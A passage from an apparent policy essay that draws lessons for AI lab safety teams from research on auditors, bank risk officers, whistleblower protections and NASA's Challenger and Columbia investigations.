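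The experiment also can't show whether the $3 offer reduced the bias, because every adviser got it. It shows only that a lot of bias remained. The private valuation came after the public report, so some advisers may have wanted to be consistent with what they had already reported. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but think working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. If so, a lab could ask reviewers to record a private verdict before taking any public position on a launch.

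Accuracy pay seems to have worked in Gujarat, yet it left a large bias in Pittsburgh. I doubt the tiny Pittsburgh bonus fully explains the difference. Gujarat auditors only had to take the measurement to be accurate, while the Pittsburgh advisers had nothing to measure, and most couldn't tell how far off they were. Penalties and bonuses can discourage people from writing down numbers they know are false, but they help much less when people can't see the error.

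### Does reporting to the board make auditors stricter?

Internal auditors, like AI safety staff, work for the company they check. The standard advice is for auditors to report to the board, usually to its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. The experiments give this advice only patchy support.

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than when reporting it to management. As a result, they gave the committee lower risk ratings.

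Perhaps auditors feel that telling the board means going over the heads of managers they still have to work with. Or they may want to be surer of their facts before they alarm the directors, in which case the lower rating isn't necessarily worse. Breaking the fraud assessment into parts didn't bring the expected benefits either, which is mildly discouraging for labs that hope a more structured form will improve judgements.

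*The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship* (Boyle, 2012) found that internal auditors rated the risk of failures in the company's controls higher when the head of audit reported mainly to the chair of the audit committee. They also rated fraud risk higher, but that effect was only marginally significant.

The same experiment varied what the auditors' department told the public. Auditors rated fraud risk higher when the department had to publish an assurance about the company's controls. A public report that only described the department's activities didn't have this effect. AI labs already publish long accounts of the tests they run on their models. Boyle's result suggests that safety staff might be more careful if they also had to state publicly whether the safeguards were adequate.

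A third experiment gives some support for having safety teams report to the board rather than to management. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, Gramling and Schneider (2018) found that internal auditors were somewhat less likely to call a specific control failure a "material weakness", the most serious category, when management had the main influence over their department. But when the audit committee had the main influence, auditors might under-report cases where the committee itself was the weakness. A safety team that answers to a lab's board would be badly placed to report that the board isn't doing its job.

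It is hard to say why these results differ, because the auditors were rating different things in different invented companies. None of them risked a real job or bonus. Together, the results suggest that people may go easy on whoever has power over them, and that moving the power to the board changes who benefits from that leniency. But Norman and colleagues' auditors seem to have softened their message because the audience was intimidating, which is a different problem. A board could reduce it by hearing from safety staff regularly, so that a meeting isn't itself a sign of trouble.

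### Auditors who expect to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground. Promising employees spend a few years there, learn how the business works and then move into management. These auditors check people who may soon be their bosses or colleagues.

*Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised?* (Rose, Rose and Norman, 2013) reports an experiment in which 74 internal auditors judged an aggressive way of counting revenue that management favoured. Those who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers. Giving the audit committee more power made the auditors even less objective. That power included control over promotions, so perhaps ambitious auditors assumed that the committee's directors also wanted someone who thought like a manager.

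In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) varied both the auditors' career path and their reporting line. They asked 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry to assess a major investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. When audit was not a route into management, the auditors' risk ratings were about the same whether they reported to managers or to the committee. When audit was a route into management, auditors who reported to managers gave risk ratings closer to what managers wanted.

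This suggests that the reporting line matters most for people who hope to join the managers they report to. But the auditors also had to recommend for or against the investment, and reporting to the board did not keep those recommendations independent. Auditors on the management track made more favourable recommendations, as managers wanted. To the researchers' surprise, auditors also made more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. A director who read only the risk ratings would have got a different impression from one who read only the recommendation.

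Not every experiment has found a problem with using internal audit as a training ground for managers. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, compared future managers with career auditors in the United States and India and found no significant difference in how they rated fraud or control risk, regardless of whether they reported to the audit committee's chair or the chief financial officer.

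Such disagreement is normal when samples are small. Hoos and colleagues had about 20 auditors in each of four groups. A comparison between two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for this sort of research. If the true effect is moderate, some experiments will miss it and others will overestimate it.

Closing the route from internal audit into management could make auditors more objective, but it could also make managers less inclined to listen to them. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) found in *The value to management of using the internal audit function* that managers rely more on recommendations from auditors who are being groomed for management, mainly because they think those auditors have more natural ability.

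These experiments suggest that advising AI labs to have safety teams report to the board is incomplete. At OpenAI, where the safety teams now sit under research, a safety researcher may well see research management as the next promotion. Sending that person's findings to a board committee would not change that ambition. A lab could instead offer senior, well-paid jobs within safety, so that people don't need the approval of the teams they review to get ahead. It would then need another way to make those teams respect safety staff.

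### How far the results apply to AI safety staff

Gujarat's auditors worked for outside firms, so they could be assigned at random and paid from a common pool. Safety staff are employees, so a lab can't fully copy this arrangement. Outside testers whom a lab selects and invites in are a closer match. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor, so AI labs are hardly unusual in choosing their own testers.

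The same paper has a little evidence about employees. It cites a 2011 comparison by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt investments more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Nobody assigned people to the teams at random, but the result suggests that where a checker sits inside a company can matter even when the same company pays everyone.

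A bigger difference is that the Gujarat auditors had a standard. The legal limit for one kind of air pollution was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and engineers with the same equipment could return to the same chimney and check an auditor's reading. Parts of AI safety testing can be checked in the same way. If a safety team reports that a model refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests, another team can send the model the same requests and count the refusals. Random repeat tests should discourage false reports here as they did in Gujarat, and they would probably be cheaper than sending engineers to factories.

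Labs would need to choose carefully what to repeat, though. If a lab has three major releases a year and each has a 20% chance of a repeat review, there is a 51% chance that nobody rechecks any of them that year. Rechecking every release, or a sample of the many individual test results behind each one, would make more sense.

The hardest questions in a safety review, such as whether the safeguards are good enough, often have no such standard. Even the $14 million figure in the Pittsburgh experiment was only the opinion of eight professors. Paying reviewers to match an outside panel would reward them for guessing what the panel thinks.

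But researchers can detect bias without knowing the right answer. The accounting cases that Moore and colleagues gave to professional auditors had no clear solution either, and the bias showed up as a difference between two randomly chosen groups. A lab could test its own reviewers the same way, by giving them all the same file on an invented model and telling a random half that the launch is next week and the rest that no date has been set. If the first half approved the model more often, the launch date would be influencing their judgement, although the lab still wouldn't know which half was right.

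## Company records: risk officers, audit rules and whistleblower protection

Company records can sometimes show whether a control role still restrains anyone after five profitable years, which an hour-long experiment can't. Banks are the best-studied case. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit hundreds of them at once, and many had already disclosed who was in charge of risk.

### The selection problem

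Firms choose most of their own controls, and those that choose strong ones may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose that 50 cautious banks each lose 10% of their value in a crisis, 50 bold banks each lose 30%, and risk officers have no effect on these losses. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold banks have a powerful risk officer, the banks with one lose 14% on average and the others lose 26%, even though the officers caused none of the 12-percentage-point difference.

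The bias can also make risk officers look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take more risk has more reason to hire one. Suppose a powerful officer does reduce a bank's loss by 5 points, but 40 of the bold banks have one and only 10 of the cautious banks do. The banks with officers now lose 21% on average and the others 14%, so the officers appear to increase losses.

Researchers can adjust for size, capital and other things that banks report, but banks don't report how willing they are to take risks. The same problem affects studies of hotlines, audit departments and anything else that companies set up voluntarily.

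### Banks with powerful risk officers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored the risk controls of 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two raised a bank's score if the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent member who had worked in finance, and if it met more often than average.

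The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. That would cut the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest reduction.

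The main rival explanation is that a cautious culture produces both strong risk officers and safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by following each bank over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. Tail risk was still lower in the year after a bank's score rose. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's culture can't explain what its peers did. Banks with higher predicted scores again had less tail risk. The second test assumes that whatever led banks of a certain size to improve their controls didn't make them safer in other ways, which is hard to check.

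A bank could also become more cautious, and so hire a strong risk officer and sell its riskiest investments in the same year. The researchers think this happens, but argue that it can't explain the whole result.

In their data, banks that had suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than their peers over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen them any faster. This counts against the idea that control staff gain authority after their own employer has a disaster. Scores did rise across the industry after 1999, but this may have been partly because a new US law had allowed banks into other kinds of business.

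The study does not clearly show which of the six ingredients someone designing a safety team should copy. Higher profits in the crisis were linked mainly to a well-paid risk officer, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to an experienced and active board committee. Over the longer period, neither ingredient on its own had a statistically significant link with tail risk in the same banks. The combination seems to matter more than any single ingredient, or else the score reflects something about a bank that none of the ingredients measures well.

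### Does it matter whom the risk officer reports to?

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and profits in the crisis than other banks. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

This evidence for board reporting is weaker than it looks because it comes from so few banks. The full sample had 372, but the researchers could find details of the reporting line for only 85, mostly large ones. Seven of these had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If returns varied as much among the 85 as in the full sample, the seven would need average returns about 28 percentage points higher than the other 78 before luck became an unlikely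 explanation. The study's adjustments for size, capital and other factors should reduce that figure, but a couple of unusual banks could still produce the result. The researchers also say they had no valid way to rule out hidden differences between the banks.

Two other popular arrangements did not help. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board lost an average of 38.5% of their share value over the 18 months from July 2007, compared with 37.9% for banks without one. A separate risk committee made no significant difference to returns either.

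Banks with a larger share of independent directors did no better, and in some tests did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed managers to maximise returns for shareholders, which before the crisis meant taking more risk. Reporting to the board would therefore protect a risk officer only if the board wanted less risk than the chief executive did. At an AI lab preparing for a stock market listing, the directors might be as impatient for a launch as the managers are.

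Risk officers also look more valuable when they are studied during the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years. In 2006, a bank with a strict risk officer would have given up profits that its rivals were still making, and its share price might have suffered. A lab's investors may likewise see no benefit from its safety team for years, and by the time they do, it could be too late to build one.

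### How appointing a risk officer could increase risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin reached a much gloomier conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and measured their use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a loan. A University of Toronto article on the research says banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

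Part of the researchers' explanation is that risk managers' beliefs had changed. In the 1980s, banks valued them for preventing disasters. During the 1990s boom, nobody worried much about disasters, and risk managers lost power. They responded by presenting themselves as able to increase profits for a given amount of risk. After a series of scandals, new laws and regulations in the early 2000s encouraged banks to promote risk managers to the top ranks, but by then many risk managers considered complex derivatives a good tool. They resemble the ethics staff who tell product teams that they are there to make a better product, except that the risk managers seem to have come to believe what they were telling others.

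The other part is moral licensing, psychologists' term for the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. For example, someone who has just given to charity may be less generous to a colleague. A bank that appoints a chief risk officer has visibly acted responsibly, so its other managers may feel that risk is being handled and check their own decisions less. Total risk can then rise even if the new officer is careful and hardworking.

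A made-up example shows how much less careful traders would have to become before hiring a risk officer made things worse. Suppose traders catch 60% of their own dangerous trades, and the bank hires an officer who catches half of what they miss. If the traders stay as careful as before, the bank catches 80%. But if they relax and catch only 10%, the officer catches half of the remaining 90% and the total falls to 55%, which is worse than having no officer. The bank is better off with the officer as long as the traders still catch more than 20% themselves.

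The same could happen at an AI lab if engineers stopped looking for dangerous behaviour because a safety team existed to find it. One could check by comparing how many problems engineers reported before and after the lab set up the team. Counting derivatives can't isolate licensing in this way, because risk officers who liked derivatives would also have increased the total. If licensing is the cause, derivatives should have increased even at banks whose risk officers distrusted them.

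Selection is again the main rival explanation. A bank that planned to expand its derivatives business had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, but Pernell told the University of Toronto that they got into far less trouble with derivatives. She wondered whether their risk officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors kept them under better control.

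The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. Pernell and colleagues compare banks that had a risk officer with banks that didn't. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had one by 2008, so the differences they found in the crisis depended more on the officer's rank and pay and on the board committee. The outcomes also differ, since a bank can hold many derivatives without losing much on them. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a bank's score and its derivatives trading in the crisis years. (An earlier draft, as Aebi and colleagues describe it, had found less trading at high-scoring banks, so that result seems to have been fragile.)

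Ellul and Yerramilli count a risk officer's place among the top executives as a strength, while Pernell and colleagues think promoting risk experts to that level was part of the problem. Both could be right if a high rank makes officers more effective at whatever they are trying to do.

### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, required bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Researchers could therefore study banks that would probably not have made these changes on their own.

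*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses records from 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. It compares the change in risk at banks that had to change because of the law with the change at banks that already complied when it passed. The required risk committees had no effect. There was weak evidence that the required risk officers increased risk, as licensing would predict.

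They also compared banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it, assuming that a bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion except for the legal duty. They again found no effect, but this result is evidence only about committees. In a 2023 summary, Balasubramanyan and colleagues explained that too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to run the test for risk officers.

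Banks became less risky after the law passed, and their annual filings used the word "risk" almost twice as often in 2015 as in 2005. But according to Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, the greater attention to risk had nothing to do with the required committees and officers. Other parts of the law, such as stress tests and limits on trading, are plausible causes of the fall in risk.

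*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* also found no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee because of the law. Banks that set one up voluntarily had less tail risk afterwards, although their share prices became more volatile overall. Members' expertise seemed to matter too. Bad loans were lower by about 0.25% of assets at banks where half the members of a voluntary committee had relevant expertise than at banks where none did. The average in 2006 was about 0.5% of assets.

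The difference between voluntary and forced committees has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps a committee works only if the bank wants it to, and reluctant banks comply only on paper, as the theory of decoupling predicts. Or perhaps the banks that could benefit from a committee already had one, and the law added committees at simpler banks that didn't need them. The second explanation is more encouraging for AI regulation, because every frontier lab has complex risks to oversee. If the first is right, a law that only required labs to appoint a head of safety would achieve little at the labs that most needed one.

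Interviews with the chairs of 14 bank risk committees suggest that the committees serve a real purpose, though chairs are unlikely to call their own committees useless. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer and thought it important that either could call the other when something was wrong. They also complained that complying with regulations took up much of the time they wanted for monitoring. That complaint is believable, and a lab's board could easily have the same problem.

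### Rotating auditors and keeping them out of management

Some rules limit how long auditors can stay with a client, in order to protect their judgement. Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm periodically since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new firms worked extra hours in their first year but charged less, then made up for the discount later. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years with a new auditor than in later years.

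An auditor who doesn't yet know the company may miss things, and at first this seems to outweigh any benefit of a new perspective. But the study compares early years with later ones under the same rule, so it can't show how bad the audits might have become if the old firm had stayed for 30 years.

Changing the individual partner in charge of an audit looks more promising. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used unusual data from China on auditors' corrections to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the successor's first year. The outgoing partner presumably didn't want a colleague to find something embarrassing in the files. Worse drafts could also explain the extra corrections, but it would be odd for drafts to get worse just as a partner's term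 was ending.

A lab could copy this by moving individual reviewers between product teams on a fixed schedule while keeping the safety team in place. Each reviewer would know that a successor would read their work, a milder check than the repeat measurements that kept auditors honest in Gujarat. The team wouldn't lose all its knowledge of a model at once.

Company data also support some of the worries about using internal audit as a training ground for managers. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (*The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision*, 2011) found that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that did this. In an accompanying experiment, outside auditors considered such internal auditors less objective, though no less competent. The higher fees suggest that outside auditors trusted the internal auditors'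 work less and did more of their own. But fees measure trust rather than actual mistakes, and companies with training programmes may be harder to audit for other reasons.

Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* that companies that moved staff through internal audit on their way to other jobs had lower-quality financial reporting. Certain safeguards, such as effective oversight by the board's audit committee, seemed to compensate, which suggests that labs may not have to ban safety researchers from moving into product work.

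### Internal hotlines and later lawsuits

Protecting a control role's budget and reporting line doesn't help much if employees are afraid to report problems to it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes more than a million reports from roughly a thousand US public companies, using records from NAVEX Global, a firm that runs reporting hotlines. Companies whose employees made one standard deviation more reports had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

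The study suggests that a busy hotline more often means that employees trust it, and that managers hear about problems before they reach court, than that the company is in trouble. If a lab receives no safety complaints all year, its employees may just think complaining is pointless or dangerous.

The study doesn't show that a lab could avoid lawsuits by encouraging more reports. Companies with decent managers may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits because employees trust the managers and the managers behave well. All the companies in the data already had a hotline, so the study is about how much people use one, not whether to have one.

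### What happens to whistleblowers and their employers

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than either the Securities and Exchange Commission or auditors. In 82% of the cases in which the employee's name became public, the employee was fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

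That figure covers only named people in major scandals and leaves out cases that companies settled quietly, so it doesn't measure the risk an ordinary employee runs by raising a concern. Suppose that 1,000 employees report something, and 950 of them do so internally and face a 5% chance of retaliation. If the other 50 go public and 80% of them suffer for it, the overall rate is about 9%. The real numbers could be better or worse. Some people may also have gone public because their employer had already pushed them out.

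A company may behave better after an employee blows the whistle, even if the whistleblower's career doesn't improve. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examined complaints to the US government from employees who said their company had retaliated against them for reporting financial misconduct. Compared with similar firms, the accused companies showed fewer signs of misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance for at least two years afterwards.

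Deterrence is a reasonable explanation, since managers who have just received a complaint know that someone is watching. But employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, and such behaviour tends to become less extreme over time anyway. Comparing the accused companies with similar firms reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Do cash rewards work?

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the rewards had an effect.

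Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) had a better test in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. Appeals courts in different parts of the United States issued rulings that made rewards easier or harder to obtain, and employees had no control over which rulings applied to them. When the financial incentives improved, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and more of them ended in a settlement, which suggests that the additional cases were not just weak ones from people hoping for a payout.

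Rulings that favoured whistleblowers might also have made cases easier to win, which would increase settlements without any change in who came forward. And rulings can help expose more fraud without preventing it. Still, this is some of the best evidence available on speaking up, because neither the companies nor their employees chose the rules.

Rewards would be harder to use for AI safety. A court can calculate how much a hospital overcharged the government and give the whistleblower a percentage, but there is no money to recover when a model could have caused a disaster and didn't. The reward would also have to be very large to matter to someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

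### Does banning retaliation reduce it?

The direct evidence on whistleblower protection is surprisingly poor. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed government staff in 1983 and 1992. Between the two surveys, Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which strengthened the ban on punishing whistleblowers. Among employees who had reported wrongdoing, the share who said they had suffered reprisals or threats rose from about a quarter to more than a third.

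The law probably didn't cause managers to retaliate more. Employees who saw wrongdoing had also become much more willing to report it. If the law encouraged people to make riskier accusations, more of them would face retaliation even if any given accusation had become safer to make. People may also have learned to recognise reprisals and call them that. But the surveys don't show that the ban worked.

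Private-sector employees gained whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the law's first three years and found that only 3.6% of employees who complained of retaliation won at the first stage, and 6.5% won on appeal. Many of the claims may have been weak, and companies may have settled the strongest ones early. The law may also have deterred some retaliation, which the records would not show. But an employee deciding whether to speak up would find these odds discouraging.

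Reducing the financial harm of retaliation may work better than forbidding it. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when their state increased unemployment benefits. States also change other policies when they raise benefits, but it makes sense that people speak up more when they can afford to lose their job. The equivalent for lab employees would be a guarantee that they keep the shares they have already earned if they are dismissed, and perhaps some continued vesting while an independent body examines the case.

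### The measured protections

The ratings in the last column reflect how well each study rules out other explanations. They apply to banks, ordinary companies and government offices, and results could differ at an AI lab.

| Protection | What researchers measured | Direction and size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, well-paid risk officer and an active, expert board committee | Share losses on banks' worst days | 5% to 13% lower for a score one standard deviation higher | Moderate; banks chose their own controls |
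| Risk officer who reports to the board | Bank returns and profits in the 2007–08 crisis | Better | Weak; only seven banks |
| Having a chief risk officer | Use of risky derivatives | Substantially more | Weak to moderate; growing banks may hire one first |
| Risk committee required by law | Volatility and worst-day losses | No reduction | Fairly strong for banks near $10 billion in assets |
| Risk officer required by law | Volatility and worst-day losses | No reduction, possibly an increase | Weak to moderate; few banks near the threshold |
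| Compulsory change of audit firm | Quality of reported earnings | Lower for the first three years | Moderate |
| Compulsory change of audit partner | Corrections to draft accounts | More in the years around the change | Moderate |
| Not using internal audit as a route into management | Outside auditors' fees and quality of accounts | Lower fees and better accounts | Weak to moderate; companies differ in other ways |
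| Well-used internal hotline | Lawsuits and settlements over three years | About 7% fewer lawsuits and 20% lower settlements | Weak to moderate; good managers could explain both |
| Cash rewards for whistleblowers | Fraud lawsuits and how they end | More lawsuits, and a larger share settled | Fairly strong for exposing fraud, untested for preventing it |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Complaints about workplace safety | More complaints | Moderate |
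| Legal ban on retaliation | Federal whistleblowers who reported reprisals or threats | Rose from about a quarter to more than a third | Weak; more people were also speaking up |

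## Accident investigations: NASA and Boeing

Company records rarely show how a safety group lost its influence, but accident investigators can demand internal memos and question the people who wrote them. US officials did this after two Space Shuttle disasters and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In each case, they found that the organisation already employed people to look for danger.

### Challenger and the silent safety staff

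On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

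The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, heard many hours of testimony before its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to the teleconference about launching in the cold, and they had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

NASA had few safety staff working on the Shuttle. Its chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one full-time job. At the Marshall centre in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. Marshall's safety workforce was also shrinking while the number of flights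 rose. NASA had declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, and its managers apparently thought that routine flights needed less checking.

The safety staff also gave up some of their own information. In 1983 NASA sharply cut the list of problems that offices such as Marshall's had to report to the Shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The director of safety in Houston had submitted the change himself, and later said the old requirements weren't productive once the Shuttle was operational. This could be capture, since he had adopted the programme's view that the Shuttle was operational, or he may just have wanted less paperwork.

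Meanwhile the seals were getting worse. Inspectors found gas leaks or erosion in this type of joint on one of the first nine flights and, by the Commission's count, on more than half of the next sixteen. Nobody at NASA charted the trend, though Wiley Bunn, head of reliability at Marshall, told the Commission that "the data just jumps off the page at you" if someone assembles the figures properly.

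The trend in seal problems was probably less obvious at the time. The Commission's count implies problems on at least eight of the last fifteen flights before Challenger. If every flight had been equally likely to have one, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing so few in the first nine shuttle flights. That was a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't have proved to a sceptical manager that the seals were getting worse.

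### How the damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, in which calculating managers ignored the rules. She told Columbia Magazine that she changed her mind after reading documents in the National Archives, which showed that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it.

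Vaughan found a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw damage that the design did not allow for, studied it, and either fixed the apparent cause or decided there was enough margin to fly. When the Shuttle came back, that decision became the starting point for the next one. The warnings were also hard to interpret, as Vaughan's *System Effects* describes. A flight with damage might be followed by one with none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed normal for the machine.

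A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the Shuttle had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster on each flight, it would still have had a 62% chance of surviving all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it released a model despite a known gap in its monitoring, saw no harm, and then treated the gap as acceptable for the next model.

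Vaughan also explains why the reviewers above the engineers didn't step in. They depended on the project's own analyses, and the safety staff couldn't run tests that might contradict those analyses. An outside safety panel was more independent but rarely visited. Everybody knew about the O-ring problem, so managers didn't have to hide it. The reviewers higher up received the project's conclusion that the problem was acceptable. Even a reviewer with a secure salary and a direct line to the board could have approved the launch if they had only the project's file to review.

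### Columbia, 17 years later

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damaged shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with its own workforce and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says NASA did only part of this. It opened a headquarters office that mostly set policy and gave advice, while safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990 and recommended paying for safety staff centrally, which NASA never did.

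In practice, the Shuttle programme bought safety work from the centres and decided how much it needed. The programme's manager, who was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. Careers in safety had lost prestige. One official in Houston held four safety roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. One of these roles required independently assessing work done in another.

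NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the Shuttle, allowing it to fly even though those parts did not meet the usual design rule. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers refused because the team had not shown that the flight was in danger, although the team needed the photographs to show this. Senior managers heard the engineers' concerns in a three-minute item, cut down from a 40-minute briefing. Safety staff attended meetings at every level but were largely silent.

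NASA told the Board in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the Board concluded that this did not reflect reality. The right to stop work is of little use to employees who lack the information to justify stopping, or who expect their managers to resent them for it.

NASA's reforms after Challenger did not last. Vaughan points out that NASA hired more safety staff at first. Then Congress and the White House tightened its budget while the new space station added schedule pressure, and NASA cut safety jobs again and gave more of the work to contractors. Each safe flight made the cuts look reasonable. This is roughly what we would expect if safety teams gain authority after an accident and lose it in quiet years.

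The two accounts of Columbia are not independent, though. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, and according to a history published by NASA, the Board emphasised organisational causes partly at her urging. The details about funding and job titles don't depend on her theory, but the emphasis on them might.

### An independent technical authority

The Board recommended that NASA take technical decisions away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. The Shuttle programme had controlled the schedule, the engineering standards and the waivers, so a manager who was running late could waive a standard that was causing the delay. Under the Board's proposal, a new technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, would set the standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

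This goes further than the right to advise that most safety teams have. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be a group outside the product organisation that sets the danger thresholds and is the only one that can grant exceptions.

The Board took its models from organisations with good records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its director served for at least eight years. The Navy's submarine safety programme rarely granted waivers. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit that checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches it was involved in had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

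These comparisons are weak evidence at best. Military and commercial launches use different rockets, carry different payloads and have different budgets. Because the Board chose organisations that had avoided accidents, it also could not learn whether others with the same structure had suffered them.

NASA at first gave the authority to named experts called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for a branch of engineering. A common pool funded their work, and they did not report to programme managers. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes private grumbling about how long the warrant holders were taking to assess the next shuttle flight. The chairman of the Shuttle's mission management team praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation". The grumbling is probably better evidence of influence than the praise, because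 people have little reason to complain about delays from a reviewer they can ignore.

Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005, and by early 2006 the agency was already moving the warrant holders' authority into the ordinary engineering departments of its centres. Under the new arrangement, the technical authority certified that the safety requirements were adequate, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office checked that the manager had complied. Disputes went up a separate chain to the administrator. The change kept the authority close to engineers who knew the hardware, but it gave the centres more control.

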